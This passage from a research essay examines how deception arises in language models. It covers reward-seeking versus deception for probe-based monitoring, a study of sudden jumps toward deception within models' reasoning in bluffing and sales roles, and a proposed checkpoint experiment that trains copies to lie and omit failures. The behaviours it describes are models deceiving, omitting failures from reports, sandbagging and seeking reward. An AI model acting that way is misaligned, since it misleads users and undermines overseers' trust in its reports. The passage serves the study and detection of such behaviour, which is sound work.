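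The difference between reward-seeking and deception matters for monitoring. A probe for reward-seeking might stay active through hours of honest work, since honest work is usually the way to earn reward. A developer could infer from this that the model's honesty was conditional, but not that the current response was deceptive.

Reward-seeking may not be a single cause either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that it is one of a family of motives that training favours about equally. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want reward for its own sake or only to avoid being modified, and their test doesn't distinguish between the two. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may show on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

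### Jumps within a single response

Dishonesty can also develop within a single response. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) measured this in four models that reason in writing before they act. The models played five roles that gave them a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, such as bluffing at cards, selling a car with hidden defects, or negotiating a job offer. The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning after a given sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. Repeating this at different sentences showed how the chance of deception changed as the reasoning progressed.

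The chance of deception often stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. The researchers counted any rise of more than 30 percentage points at one sentence as a commitment to deceive. Such jumps appeared in 58% of one model's deceptive responses but only 16% of another's. On average, the first jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. When people read the reasoning up to the sentence before a jump, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. Adding the sentence where the jump occurred raised this to 79%.

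A hidden variable that rises steadily can still produce a jump in the chance of deception that looks like a switch turning on. Suppose that a deception variable rises by the same amount with every sentence, and the model deceives if the variable ends above a certain level. With some randomness still to come, the chance of deception might go from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Two of those steps exceed 30 points.

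A strongly linked network can produce a jump of the same size. In the earlier network of lying, omission and sandbagging, with links of 0.5, the chance of lying rises from 50% when nothing else is known to 81% once the model has committed to an omission. With links of 0.2, it would rise only to 62%. Because the network has an exact common-cause equivalent, in which the omission reveals a high value of the hidden variable, the size of the jump can't show which mechanism produced it.

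The chance of deception can jump at a sentence without any deceptive mechanism. Averaged over the sentences a model might write next, weighted by their probability, that chance must equal its current value. If it is 40% now and the next sentence has a 50% chance of raising it to 75%, the other possible sentences must lower it to 5% on average. A model that chose its card announcement at random and wrote the choice down would show a jump at that sentence, much as Shkolnikov's models stuck to an option they had picked by chance.

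The researchers' other experiments bear more directly on whether the roles share a mechanism. Classifiers trained on the models' attention patterns in four roles recognised jumps in the fifth with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, while classifiers that used only words did little better than chance. The signal is modest, and it doesn't show that deception builds up before a jump, because the classifiers' input included the sentence where the jump occurred.

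They then chose between 0.8% and 8.3% of the attention heads, using only the card game. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in the other four roles, a much larger effect than replacing random heads had. This is some of the better evidence for a shared component. However, the heads might carry the content of whatever sentence comes next, honest or not. If so, outputs from any different sentence would make the original one less likely. Swapping outputs between two honest continuations with different choices would test this.

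When the researchers used the same heads to steer one model for just the first 50 word fragments after the chosen point, the share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63% to 52% on average. The labels are also imperfect. In a role where the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest route counts as deception, so some moves labeled deceptive may be poor navigation.

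To distinguish a network from a threshold, researchers could write the crucial sentence themselves and insert it into reasoning that was heading towards honesty. In a network, the inserted sentence should raise the chance of further deception as much as the model's own sentence would. If deception instead depends on a hidden variable that the text doesn't affect, the chance would stay the same. Researchers could also take readings before a natural jump, since a variable approaching a threshold should be rising while the model's text still looks innocent.

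### A checkpoint study

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved at one stage of training. Comparing checkpoints from an ordinary training run would not show whether the model has one deception variable or several dishonest tendencies, because all the behaviours that graders like increase together. A better study would control which behaviours training could reward, and when.

Researchers could start with 40 copies of one model. In stage one, all the copies would answer questions in a format that allows lying but not omission or sandbagging. A random half would get higher reward for certain false answers, and the other half for true ones. In stage two, every copy would practise writing reports in which leaving out a failure sometimes earns higher reward. Throughout both stages, the researchers would test omission on separate tasks that never earn reward.

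| Account | Omission at the end of stage one | Omission during stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Deception variable | Already higher in the copies that learned to lie | These copies start ahead |
| Mutualism through reward | The same in both groups | Grows faster in the copies that learned to lie |
| Shared reward only | The same in both groups | Grows equally fast in both groups |
| Reward-seeking | Depends on what each copy believes the grader rewards | Changes if researchers change that belief |

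Stage one rules out the graders' preferences as an explanation, since no response could earn reward by omitting anything. Random assignment answers the objection to Kievit's studies, because schooling or its equivalent can't differ systematically between the groups. Stage two is informative mainly if both groups start it with the same rate of omission. If the copies that learned to lie already omit more, Geodesic's feedback effect could widen the gap without any further effect from lying. Half of the copies should also go through the stages in the opposite order, because mutualism requires that omission increase lying as well.

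The tests need to be close together. The features that Soubki and colleagues tracked changed mostly within five updates, so checkpoints 50 updates apart could make changes that happened in a clear order look simultaneous. Each test also needs enough tasks. With 400 tasks, a true omission rate of 20% will usually be measured as 16% to 24%, which could hide a small early difference in any one copy. Averaging over 20 copies in each group would make such a difference much easier to see.

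If the researchers also used a probe, they would need to retest it on newly labelled responses at every checkpoint. Rewarding false answers might also teach the copies to play a careless or hostile character, so the researchers should measure how often the copies insult users and make honest mistakes, as well as how often they omit information.
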